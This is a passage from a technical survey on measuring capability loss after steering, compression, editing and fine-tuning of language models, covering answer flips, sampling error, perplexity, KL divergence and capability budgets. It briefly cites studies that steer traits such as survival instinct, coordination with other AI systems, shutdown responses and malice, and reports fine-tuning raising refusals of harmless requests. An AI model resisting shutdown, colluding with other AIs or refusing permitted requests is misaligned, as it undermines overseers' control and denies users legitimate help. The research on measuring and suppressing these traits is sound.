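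In 2024, Dutta and colleagues measured these hidden changes by counting *flips*, answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their flip rate is therefore F + G. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. If they had also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, the MMLU flip rate would have been 43 percent higher.

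Gains nearly balance losses because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and so change more often than right ones, though only some of them change to the right option. With one 4-bit scheme, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. If its accuracy were 60 percent, the changed right answers would lower it by 3.0 points. The changed wrong answers would make up 5.3 percent of all questions, and if a third of them landed on the right option, that would restore 1.8 points. Dutta and colleagues found that the proportion is typically higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. The net loss would then be about a point or less, even with around five percent of answers switching between right and wrong.

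Flips can matter even when accuracy stays about the same. Compressed models with many flips did worse than the originals on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should copy the original, so any difference is a flaw. An intervention is meant to change some answers, but the same argument applies to off-target questions, whose answers should stay the same. A flip rate combines changes for better and for worse, so researchers should report F and G separately. They can also count flips token by token in ordinary text and compare the probabilities directly.

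### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might ask, so a measured loss is only an estimate. Each question contributes +1 to the loss if the model went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is therefore

SE = √[(F + G − (F − G)²) / n].

Suppose a model's answers change from right to wrong on 4 percent of 1,500 questions and from wrong to right on 3 percent. The net loss is 1 point, with a standard error of √(0.0699/1,500), or about 0.7 points. The table compares this case with two others that have the same net loss and number of questions.

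| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 4% | 3% | 1.0 | 0.68 | −0.3 to 2.3 |
| 7% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.93 | −0.8 to 2.8 |

A developer who will accept a loss of at most 1 point can't verify that limit with the middle result. If 7 percent of answers had flipped, the interval would reach 1.3 points even with a measured loss of zero. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the standard error at that flip rate falls to 0.22 points, so the whole interval would be under the limit if the measured loss were below about 0.56 points.

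These figures depend on giving both models the same questions. At 60 percent accuracy, two separate random sets of 1,500 questions would produce a standard error of 1.8 points, because one set might be harder. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* avoids this by using one fixed sample of 2,000 questions for every model and steering strength. Readers still need F and G as well as the two accuracies to calculate the paired error, which is another reason to report F and G.

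With 171 questions, a flip rate of only 7 percent gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. The overall losses in *Mind the Performance Gap* are far too large for sampling error to explain, but small differences in accuracy between its 14 requests mean little. The steered 8B model scored 60.8 percent when asked to be concise and 61.4 percent when asked to be persuasive, a difference of one question.

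### The dispute over persona vectors

A disagreement about preventative steering shows how much the assessment of an intervention can depend on MMLU. A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune a model on data that might teach it that trait, then remove the vector afterward. They hope the model will learn less of the trait because the vector already supplies it. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, who proposed the method, reported "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities" as measured by MMLU.

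A critic questioned whether their results supported this, pointing out that a steering coefficient of 1.0 lowered the "evil" trait score from about 90 to about 50 but also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58 to about 50 percent. That eight-point drop is large because random guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost about a quarter of its 33 points above chance. The drop is also too large to be sampling error on a test of ordinary size.

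The results on harmless data look much better. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice while applying the "evil" vector with a coefficient of 3.0. The original model scored 72.4 percent on MMLU, the model fine-tuned without steering scored 68.8 percent, and the model fine-tuned with this preventative steering scored 72.3 percent. Steering seems to have prevented the loss in accuracy from fine-tuning.

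The two sets of figures are compatible, because the training data and the models' starting scores differed. "Little-to-no" fairly describes the medical result but, if the critic's approximate figures are right, is too generous for the "evil" one.

MMLU accuracy also failed to reflect a side effect reported in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, and tried to stop this from increasing hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 percent. With just enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79 percent, while MMLU accuracy held steady. Steering the finished model instead, again just enough to control hallucination, cut new-fact accuracy to 37 percent and substantially lowered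 MMLU accuracy. Preventative steering was clearly the better method, but it still lowered new-fact accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar side effect. The same Qwen model was fine-tuned on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. Preventative steering lowered the malice score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also lowered the share of capital letters in the model's answers from 99.4 to 50.8 percent. Writing in capitals is harmless, so a more selective method would have let the model learn it. MMLU could not have revealed this loss because it tests what a model already knows, not how well it learns from fine-tuning.

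## Perplexity and divergence as the capability axis

Benchmark accuracy changes only when a model's answers change, so researchers often use a finer measure based on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of ordinary text. This requires no questions or answer key, and a few pages provide thousands of tokens.

### Three measures and a small example

For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, perplexity is

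PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

KL divergence and total variation (TV) compare two models at the same point in a text. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the changed model gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) and TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

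TV and KL are both zero when the models agree exactly. TV is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it can't exceed 1. KL has no upper limit and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Researchers usually average both over all the tokens in a text.

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens are possible.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | TV | KL | Perplexity of "Canberra" |
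|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Version A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.090 | 2.50 |
| Version B | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.157 | 1.25 |

Version A now gives the wrong city a higher probability than the right one, while version B gives the right city a higher probability than before. TV is the same for both, and KL is larger for version B, the better model. Perplexity ranks them correctly because it depends on which token actually comes next.

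### Distance is not always damage

Dutta and colleagues call accuracy and perplexity capability metrics, and KL and flips distance metrics. Distance metrics suit off-target text, where an intervention should change nothing. But a researcher who labels the KL axis "capability loss" counts version B's improvement as damage.

Perplexity has a different weakness. Gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. When Dutta and colleagues compared original and compressed models token by token on WikiText, the differences in log-probability looked like symmetric noise. Such noise leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, unchanged however large the individual differences are. If the noise is in the logits, the cancellation is incomplete because probabilities must sum to one. Small random noise then raises the average prediction error by roughly the KL divergence between the original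 and altered models.

Perplexity also depends on both a model's accuracy and its confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses between two options with accuracy a and always gives its choice the probability c. The log of its perplexity is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). With 70 percent accuracy and 70 percent confidence, perplexity is 1.84. With 80 percent accuracy and 99 percent confidence, it is 2.53, so the more accurate model scores worse. An intervention that changes a model's confidence but none of its answers can therefore change its perplexity.

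Perplexity on text written by the original model also measures distance from that model. For tokens sampled from the original model p, the expected increase in log loss under the modified model q is Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ − log qᵢ), which is the KL divergence. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) scored a steered Llama 3 8B on the original model's answers and found that perplexity worsened on almost all topics, even with weak steering. The paper takes this as a sign of harm, but KL is never negative, so even a harmless change would be expected to raise perplexity on such text.

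Whether distance from the original model predicts capability loss depends on how badly damaged the models are. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 compressed versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL and average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, it was 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. Fourteen variants of the measurement, including several based on perplexity, gave the same result.

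Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation would not be significant, which makes the non-significant result partly circular. They got similar results when they instead kept every version that retained at least 99 percent of the original's score. These groups have only 16 to 22 models each and a narrow range of scores, so a weak relationship could still exist.

KL predicted how many answers changed between right and wrong. Among the closest versions, its correlation with that number was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. That number is F + G, the losses plus the gains, whereas the change in accuracy depends on F − G. In badly damaged models most changes are losses, so the sum and the difference move together.

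### The text matters

Perplexity on real text measures how well a model predicts that text, and an intervention can affect some kinds of writing much more than others. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that steering every layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its perplexity on human-written comments by 24 to 26 percent. Earlier papers had reported rises of 1.5 to 7.2 percent on Wikipedia text. The 2026 paper did not test whether the choice of text explains the gap, but a developer who allowed a 10 percent rise would accept the Wikipedia results and reject those on comments.

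Text that resembles the target behavior is a particularly bad choice for measuring perplexity. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* describes an earlier experiment in which a steering vector made from the word "worst" raised perplexity on positive reviews and lowered it on negative ones. A model steered toward negativity should find negative reviews easier to predict, so a fall in perplexity there measures the behavior and provides little evidence about capability. Researchers should use several kinds of text unrelated to the target and report each result separately. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so the natural comparison is with the same model before the intervention.

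### Scoring a model's own output

Some papers measure the perplexity of text that the changed model writes. A broken model can score well on this measure because repetitive text is easy to predict. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) showed that a repeated sentence becomes more probable with almost every repetition, and *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that the probabilities of its tokens quickly level off near certainty. If the first 10 tokens of a 100-token response each have a probability of 10 percent and the other 90 are a loop with probabilities of 99 percent, the perplexity is 1.27, compared with 5 for a normal response whose tokens each have a probability of 20 percent.

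*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) tested whether steering could leave a detectable signature in text. Strong steering toward formal writing gave Qwen3 1.7B's output a perplexity only 1.15 times that of unsteered text, although one response in ten had collapsed into a loop. Weaker steering toward formal or complex writing lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times the unsteered level, apparently by making the text more generic.

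Pletenev therefore uses the absolute value of the log of the ratio, which counts a fall in perplexity the same as an equivalent rise. That alone would not have caught the loops, since a ratio of 1.15 is still close to 1. A separate rule rejects any setting where more than 5 percent of responses are empty or mostly repeat the same four-word sequences.

Repetition and length skew perplexity even when a different model scores the text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found this in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which tested steering, fine-tuning and prompting on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The ratio of distinct words to total words followed a judge's fluency grades more closely than perplexity did.

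### An alarm for collapse

Perplexity on real text is much better at detecting a wrecked model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit could ruin a model, and proposed perplexity as a low-compute way to detect the damage. In one case, they used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Microsoft, not Apple, made a product called Motion. Perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, where guessing gets 50 percent, fell from 71 to 55 percent. Yet this edit got a perfect score on the usual check for side effects, which measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Another edit that had barely affected perplexity or PIQA scored zero on the same check.

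To test perplexity as a warning sign of collapse, Yang and colleagues edited three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to produce versions of each at 23 perplexity levels, from normal to about 50,000. They measured perplexity on English sentences from books, Wikipedia and the web, and higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task they tried. They then screened single ROME edits from a standard set of counterfactual facts, using only 50 sentences and a perplexity threshold of 1,000. They found 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B.

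*KnowledgeDebugger* reproduced the effect by editing a model to place China in Antarctica, which raised perplexity 50-fold, while two ordinary edits hardly changed it. Other researchers have also adopted perplexity as a warning sign of collapse, and *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses the same 50 sentences to check for it.

Yang and colleagues intended perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to make fine comparisons. In their experiments, 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT, a method that extends ROME to several layers, raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 37 to about 100. The model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions without answer options, fell from 18.6 to 1.2 percent. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 would not have flagged this model.

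Later evidence makes it hard to find a threshold that works for every method. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports the effects of applying 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with several editors and compares them with the effects of random weight changes. The table includes a control in which MEMIT replaced each fact's answer with another fact's.

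| Version | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.80 | 62.75% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% |
| MEMIT, shuffled answers | 14.65 | 28.25% |
| Strongest random noise | 25.97 | 37.25% |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 28.96 | 62.75% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50% |

LoRA nearly tripled perplexity without changing the MMLU score, while AlphaEdit reached almost the same perplexity and scored close to chance. The shuffled edits lowered MMLU nearly as much as AlphaEdit did, at half that perplexity. The same rise in perplexity can therefore accompany very different losses in capability, depending on the kind of intervention.

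Both measures can miss milder damage. Anand also gave the models retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading, and asked factual questions that the edits had not targeted. With MEMIT, accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.4 percent, even though perplexity had risen by only 17 percent and the MMLU score had fallen by about two points. The test was deliberately harsh, because every question came with conflicting documents.

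### How divergence becomes token flips

Perplexity and KL divergence have no obvious practical unit, unlike a flip, which is a change in the model's most likely next token. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) worked out how to convert divergence into flips, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

The alterations belonged to nine families. Four reduced the precision of weights or of the stored activations that a model reuses while generating text, three set some weights to zero, one removed whole layers, and one added random noise to the weights. Felicio gave the original and altered models the same text, so that both predicted each token from the same preceding tokens. The texts included math problems, MMLU questions and Wikipedia.

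The square-root relationship between flips and KL follows from a short calculation. Suppose an alteration adds εuᵢ to the logit of token i, where ε is small. The new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(εuᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(εuⱼ).

Substituting these into the formula for KL gives

KL = log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(εuⱼ) − ε Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ ≈ ½ε² Var(u),

where Var(u) is the variance of u under the original probabilities. The terms proportional to ε cancel, so doubling ε quadruples KL.

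Flips depend on the gap g between the two highest logits. The alteration changes this gap by Δg = ε(u₁ − u₂), and the order reverses if the gap shrinks by more than g. Let ρ be the density of gaps near zero, meaning the share of tokens per unit of gap. If alterations widen gaps as often as they narrow them, and the size of the shift does not depend on the gap, then

flip rate ≈ ½ρ E|Δg|,

where E|Δg| is the average size of the shift. This is proportional to ε, and therefore to the square root of KL. Four times the KL should produce about twice as many flips.

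For small changes, TV is also proportional to ε, so flips should rise in direct proportion to TV. If only two tokens compete and small gaps are evenly spread, the ratio of flips to TV is exactly 1. Real text departs from these conditions in two ways that mostly offset each other. Across the 802 copies, Felicio measured a median ratio of 1.05, and 95 percent of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. A TV of 0.04 therefore means about 4 percent of tokens flip.

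The square-root relationship also held, but the coefficient that converts √KL into the fraction of tokens that flip ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 percent of tokens flip. Most of this fourfold spread comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. For example, a 100-token text where every token has a KL of 0.01 has the same average KL as one where four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero. But flips follow the average of the square roots, which is 0.10 for the first text and 0.02 for the second, so the first should have about five times as many flips. Math solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain.

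This matters when comparing results from different reports. Felicio took pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and counted how often each divergence measure was lower for the model with more flips.

| Comparison | KL wrong | TV wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

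Within one model and one text, KL is almost as good as TV. Across reports, KL is wrong in about 11 percent of pairs, while TV is wrong in about 1 percent.

Code was a harder test. Felicio wrote down five predictions before generating a set of Python solutions with eight of the models. The ratio of flips to TV stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, but three predictions involving KL each failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that every family would stay within 5.5 percent of a shared KL curve, failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43 percent. Removing half of a model's weights spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens, so KL understated the flips. TV also had failures in a later test on three new models, where the median ratio of flips to TV on code fell below Felicio's predicted range for Mistral Nemo (0.91) and Granite (0.987).

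All this evidence comes from compression and noise, and Felicio warns that fine-tuning and adapters such as LoRA need their own checks. The square-root relationship may well carry over to weak steering, because a small vector also moves the logits roughly in proportion to its strength. The ratio near 1 is less certain to carry over, since it relies on changes that act like random noise. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that some learned steering vectors raised WikiText perplexity to 276 and 401, while random vectors left it near its original level. Edits can also cause sudden collapse, and calculations for small changes don't apply there. Anyone using TV to estimate flips after steering or editing should first measure both at several strengths. Counting flips directly requires no extra model runs.

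### Small changes and long answers

Likelihood measures are most useful when an intervention is too weak to change many answers. If a correct option's probability falls from 90 to 50 percent, accuracy may not change, but the log loss on that token rises by 0.59 nats. After 100 edits, Anand's cautious LoRA had raised perplexity from 9.8 to 22.1, while its MMLU score was still identical to the original model's. The rise doesn't show what the model lost, but it is a good reason to investigate further.

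Perplexity and divergence are much less reliable for work that takes many steps. Perplexity on a fixed text, and KL and TV as Felicio measured them, score each token with the preceding text held fixed. When a model generates its own text, an early mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance at each token of making a mistake it can't recover from. If these chances are independent, 63 percent of its 200-token solutions will contain at least one such mistake, although a 0.5 percent error rate may hardly affect an average over tokens.

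Veličković and colleagues studied how transformers copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a transformer of a common type can copy one endless pattern with complete certainty at every length, there are other strings that it copies incorrectly while its average prediction error approaches zero. This is possible because a single wrong digit makes the whole copy incorrect but barely changes the average.

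Dutta and colleagues found that compressing models to 8 or 4 bits flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers between right and wrong on GSM8K, but only 2 to 4 percent on TriviaQA, which requires less reasoning. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B at the same KL of 0.10 on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

Measuring KL on the task itself did not help much with code either. Nikolić and colleagues took programming problems that exactly one of two compressed models had solved, and picked the model with the lower KL on each problem. In five comparisons, this found the successful model only 42 to 49 percent of the time. Two programs can share few tokens and both work, and a single wrong token can break a program that otherwise matches the original. Researchers therefore need to run the programs to find out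 whether they work.

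## Held-out task suites and capability budgets

No single test covers everything a model can do, so researchers often evaluate a changed model on a suite of tests for different abilities. Many also set a capability budget, the largest loss they will accept on certain protected benchmarks, and then use the strongest intervention setting that stays within it. The budget limits only measured losses, so a poor choice of tests can lead a developer to pick a harmful setting.

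### Two meanings of "held out"

Researchers use "held out" in two senses. It can mean new questions from a protected benchmark, as when someone chooses a steering strength with 1,500 MMLU questions and checks it on 1,500 others. It can also mean a whole ability that the researcher didn't use in making the choice, such as arithmetic when they used only MMLU.

Retesting a setting on new questions shows whether it passed by luck. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving model updates, explains that a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance, but biased once someone uses it to pick the best of many candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change lowers the true score by an amount e, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16 percent of the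 time, and in those cases the measured score will be too high by an average of 1.53e.

The same arithmetic applies to budgets. If a setting truly lowers the MMLU score by 3 points, the standard error is 1 point and the limit is 2 points, the setting will pass 16 percent of the time. When it does, its measured loss will average about 1.5 points, half the true loss. A fresh set of questions would correct this error, but it would not reveal damage to an ability that MMLU doesn't test.

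### Why a budget favors hidden damage

In the earlier hypothetical comparison of methods X and Y, if we allowed a loss of at most 3 points on MMLU, we would choose X at its strongest setting, which loses 1.2 points on MMLU but 15 on GSM8K. Testing on new MMLU questions would lead to the same choice, because X's MMLU loss really is small.

Large behavior changes usually damage some capabilities. A setting that combines a large change with a small MMLU loss may be unusually precise, or it may damage abilities that MMLU doesn't measure. Both kinds of setting fit within the budget, and the more layers, vectors and methods a researcher tries, the more likely they are to select one with hidden damage. If only the strength varies, the researcher raises it until a score covered by the budget falls too far, which also reduces any ability outside the budget that declines with strength.

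*SAEBench* (2025) uses a rule of this kind to compare sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into features that researchers can adjust separately. It tries many settings for suppressing features to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. It then discards any setting with an accuracy of 0.99 or less (presumably relative to the original model) on parts of MMLU unrelated to biology, and reports the strongest removal among the rest. Because this accuracy check leaves out biology, the rule could select a setting that also erased much of the model's harmless biology knowledge.

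One way to avoid the bias is to ignore capability when choosing the strength. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) picks the strength that gives the most control over the target behavior on a calibration set, freezes it, and then tests capability. This favors no capability benchmark, but the chosen strength may be higher than necessary. With a steering method called PCA, Llama 2 7B lost 20 points on RACE, a reading comprehension test, and 14 on MMLU. The losses might have been much smaller at a lower strength.

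### How Raj sets and checks a budget

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest discarding intervention strengths at which the output clearly degenerates, then maximizing the target concept while keeping prediction error within a limit. Raj sets the limit on benchmark accuracy instead, and chooses a setting on one set of data and checks it on another. Raj's experiment covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems.

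Raj divides the questions for each behavior into three groups, using the first to produce the steering vectors and the second to help choose a layer. To choose it, Raj tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tries nine strengths from −2 to +2 at nine layers around the best one. Raj picks the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions, regardless of its effect on capability.

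Capability enters only when Raj chooses the strength. The protected benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). For each benchmark k and strength α, Raj calculates the change in accuracy and takes the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval, Lₖ(α). The margin is the worst of the three,

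M(α) = minₖ Lₖ(α),

and a strength is allowed if M(α) ≥ −ε, where the limit ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed strengths, Raj picks the one with the largest behavior gain. Zero is always a candidate, so the procedure can end with the unsteered model.

This rule is stricter than a limit on measured loss because it applies the limit to the confidence bound. In the earlier example, the measured loss was 1 point and the interval reached 2.3, so the result would fail a 1-point limit but pass a 3-point one.

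Raj then freezes the setting and tests it on the third group of behavior questions and on new questions from each protected benchmark. The setting passes if the interval for the behavior gain is entirely above zero and all three benchmarks again satisfy the limit. If it fails, Raj does not choose another setting.

### How many settings survived

Four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions make 56 combinations.

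| Limit (points) | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Survived both checks | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the average behavior gain was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones, so luck in the selection hardly mattered. At the 1-point limit, most failures were on capability, with 23 of the 24 settings passing the behavior check but only 9 passing the capability check. At the 3-point limit, 48 of the 55 settings passed the behavior check and 44 passed the capability check.

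However, the 37.5 percent figure is weak evidence of real damage. Suppose a setting has no effect on average accuracy but flips 4 percent of answers, half in each direction. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is √(0.04/1,500), or 0.52 points, so the lower bound lies about 1 point below the measured change. This harmless setting would pass a 1-point limit only when it showed no measured loss, about half the time. If errors on the three benchmarks are independent, it would pass all three only one time in eight. With a 3-point limit, it would almost always pass.

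Raj acknowledges that low survival at the 1-point limit may partly reflect cautious bounds on small samples. Testing on more questions would reduce this problem. If a researcher used half of the 14,042 MMLU questions for selection and half for confirmation, the same harmless setting would pass each half about 99 percent of the time. ARC-Challenge has too few questions for this, so a 1-point limit on it will often reject harmless settings.

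### Losses outside the budget

Raj also took the settings chosen under the 3-point limit and tested them on GSM8K and WikiText, which had not been used to choose them. WikiText perplexity rose by an average of 6.63 percent, and GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the limit on the protected benchmarks. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops on GSM8K were statistically distinguishable from zero.

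The other 42 results don't show that arithmetic ability was unharmed, because Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers change from right to wrong and 10 percent change from wrong to right. The standard error of that 10-point loss is 6.7 points, so the 95 percent interval would run from about −3 to 23. The average over all 56 results is more reliable, but the settings for each model share the same 64 questions and the same baseline, so an unusually high baseline score would exaggerate every drop for that model.

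The large GSM8K loss is consistent with the budget favoring settings with hidden damage, but GSM8K may be more fragile. All three protected benchmarks compare the probabilities of answers the researcher supplies, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps while the steering vector acts on each new token.

Stronger steering was associated with larger losses on both unprotected tests. Raj measured strength as the length of the added vector relative to the usual length of the activations. The rank correlation between strength and loss was 0.82 on WikiText and 0.57 on GSM8K. A developer who needs a certain amount of behavior change should therefore use the weakest setting that achieves it, even if a stronger one stays within the budget.

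*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) takes this approach with a very small model. It compares 160 configurations on training data and breaks ties in favor of those that cause fewer unintended changes, intervene less often and steer less strongly. The winning configuration also limits how far the combined probability of the two answers can fall to 0.02. The researchers froze this configuration before the validation and held-out tests.

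### Mean, minimum or count

A suite produces one change in accuracy for each test, Δₖ, and researchers usually want to summarize them. With K tests and a damage threshold τ, the common choices are:

- the mean, (1/K) Σₖ Δₖ
- the minimum, minₖ Δₖ
- the count of damaged tests, meaning those with Δₖ ≤ −τ

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, provide the data to compare all three. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks, such as medical exam questions, making 14 cases. They then tested each model on nine other benchmarks and counted a benchmark as damaged if accuracy fell by at least 3 points. Fine-tuning damaged at least one benchmark in 13 of the 14 cases. Of the 126 individual results, 30 were damaged, 55 improved and 41 changed by less than 3 points. Four of the Qwen cases show how much the summaries can differ:

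| Fine-tuning task | Mean change (points) | Worst change (points) | Damaged benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | −7.6 | −91.8 (GSM8K) | 4 of 9 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | −2.1 | −35.9 (GSM8K) | 3 of 9 |
| WikiQA (ranking answers) | +7.3 | −11.8 (TriviaQA) | 2 of 9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | +10.8 | −8.4 (MATH-500) | 2 of 9 |

After training on medical questions, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. That drop alone would lower the mean by 10.2 points, but gains on other benchmarks offset some of the loss. Many of those gains may have little to do with ability. Qwen's HellaSwag score rose from 50.6 percent to between 85 and 89 percent whichever of the seven tasks it trained on. This looks more like learning how to answer multiple-choice questions than acquiring common sense.

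The collapse on GSM8K was also largely reversible. When Abro and Tahir averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, the score returned to 85.9 percent and the model kept its full gain on medical questions. Fine-tuning probably suppressed the model's arithmetic or changed how it wrote its answers, rather than erasing the skill. Without this averaging, the fine-tuned model would still have been useless for these problems.

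A repaired model can even have a lower mean score than a damaged one. After training on WikiQA, Qwen scored 73.1 percent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 35.9 percent on TriviaQA, down about 12 points on each. Averaging the weights raised these scores to 82.3 and 52.9 percent, but the mean over all nine benchmarks fell from 71.3 to 66.6 percent because the model lost large gains on other tests. Some developers would want that trade, but they could not see from the mean alone that it was available.

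Using the minimum prevents gains from cancelling losses, but it is sensitive to noise. If an intervention harms nothing and each test has an independent standard error of 1 point, the worst result will be an average loss of about 1.5 points with nine tests and 1.9 points with 20. A fixed limit on the minimum therefore becomes harder to pass as the suite grows, and small tests are especially likely to cause false alarms.

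The count measures how widespread the damage is but not how severe, so a 3-point drop counts the same as a 92-point drop. It also depends heavily on the threshold. Of Abro and Tahir's 30 damaged results, 19 were drops of less than 10 points, and with one training run per case, a few of the smallest may be due to chance.

Whether a method passes can depend on how its scores are summarized across tasks. Ding and colleagues allow a capability loss of 2 points. On average over eight target behaviors, a steering method called ITI changed Llama 2 13B's scores by −3.0 points on RACE, −2.6 on OpenBookQA (elementary science), −2.4 on GLUE (language understanding) and +1.4 on MMLU. The mean loss of 1.7 points is within the limit, but the 3.0-point loss on RACE exceeds it, and a test on MMLU alone would show a gain.

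The minimum across benchmarks is a better guide than the mean for approving a single intervention, because a higher HellaSwag score does not help a user who needs arithmetic. The mean is more useful for comparing many methods whose individual results are noisy. Since neither can be calculated from the other, researchers should publish the change on every benchmark with its confidence interval.

### What a suite should cover

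Abro and Tahir's results can be used to check how well Raj's three protected benchmarks would have worked on fine-tuned models. If a developer had allowed a measured loss of up to 3 points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, 12 of the 14 models would have passed, including the one that improved on all three but scored 1.1 percent on GSM8K. With MMLU alone, all 14 would have passed, since no model's MMLU score fell by more than 0.7 points.

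The most serious gap is in tests where a model writes its own answer. In 11 of the 13 cases with damage, the largest drop was on such a test: GSM8K in five cases, MATH-500 in three, TriviaQA in two and IFEval in one. MATH-500 consists of harder math problems, and IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit. The pattern may be weaker for other kinds of fine-tuning, because all seven training tasks had short, fixed answers. But Raj's GSM8K results are consistent with this pattern for steering, and some of Raj's steered models failed to finish their responses. A suite should therefore include tests that require long answers.

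The suite should also include safety tests that measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Fine-tuning Qwen on Winogrande lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 96 to 81 percent. Fine-tuning on WikiQA raised that share from 97 to 100 percent, but also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 2.8 to 15.6 percent.

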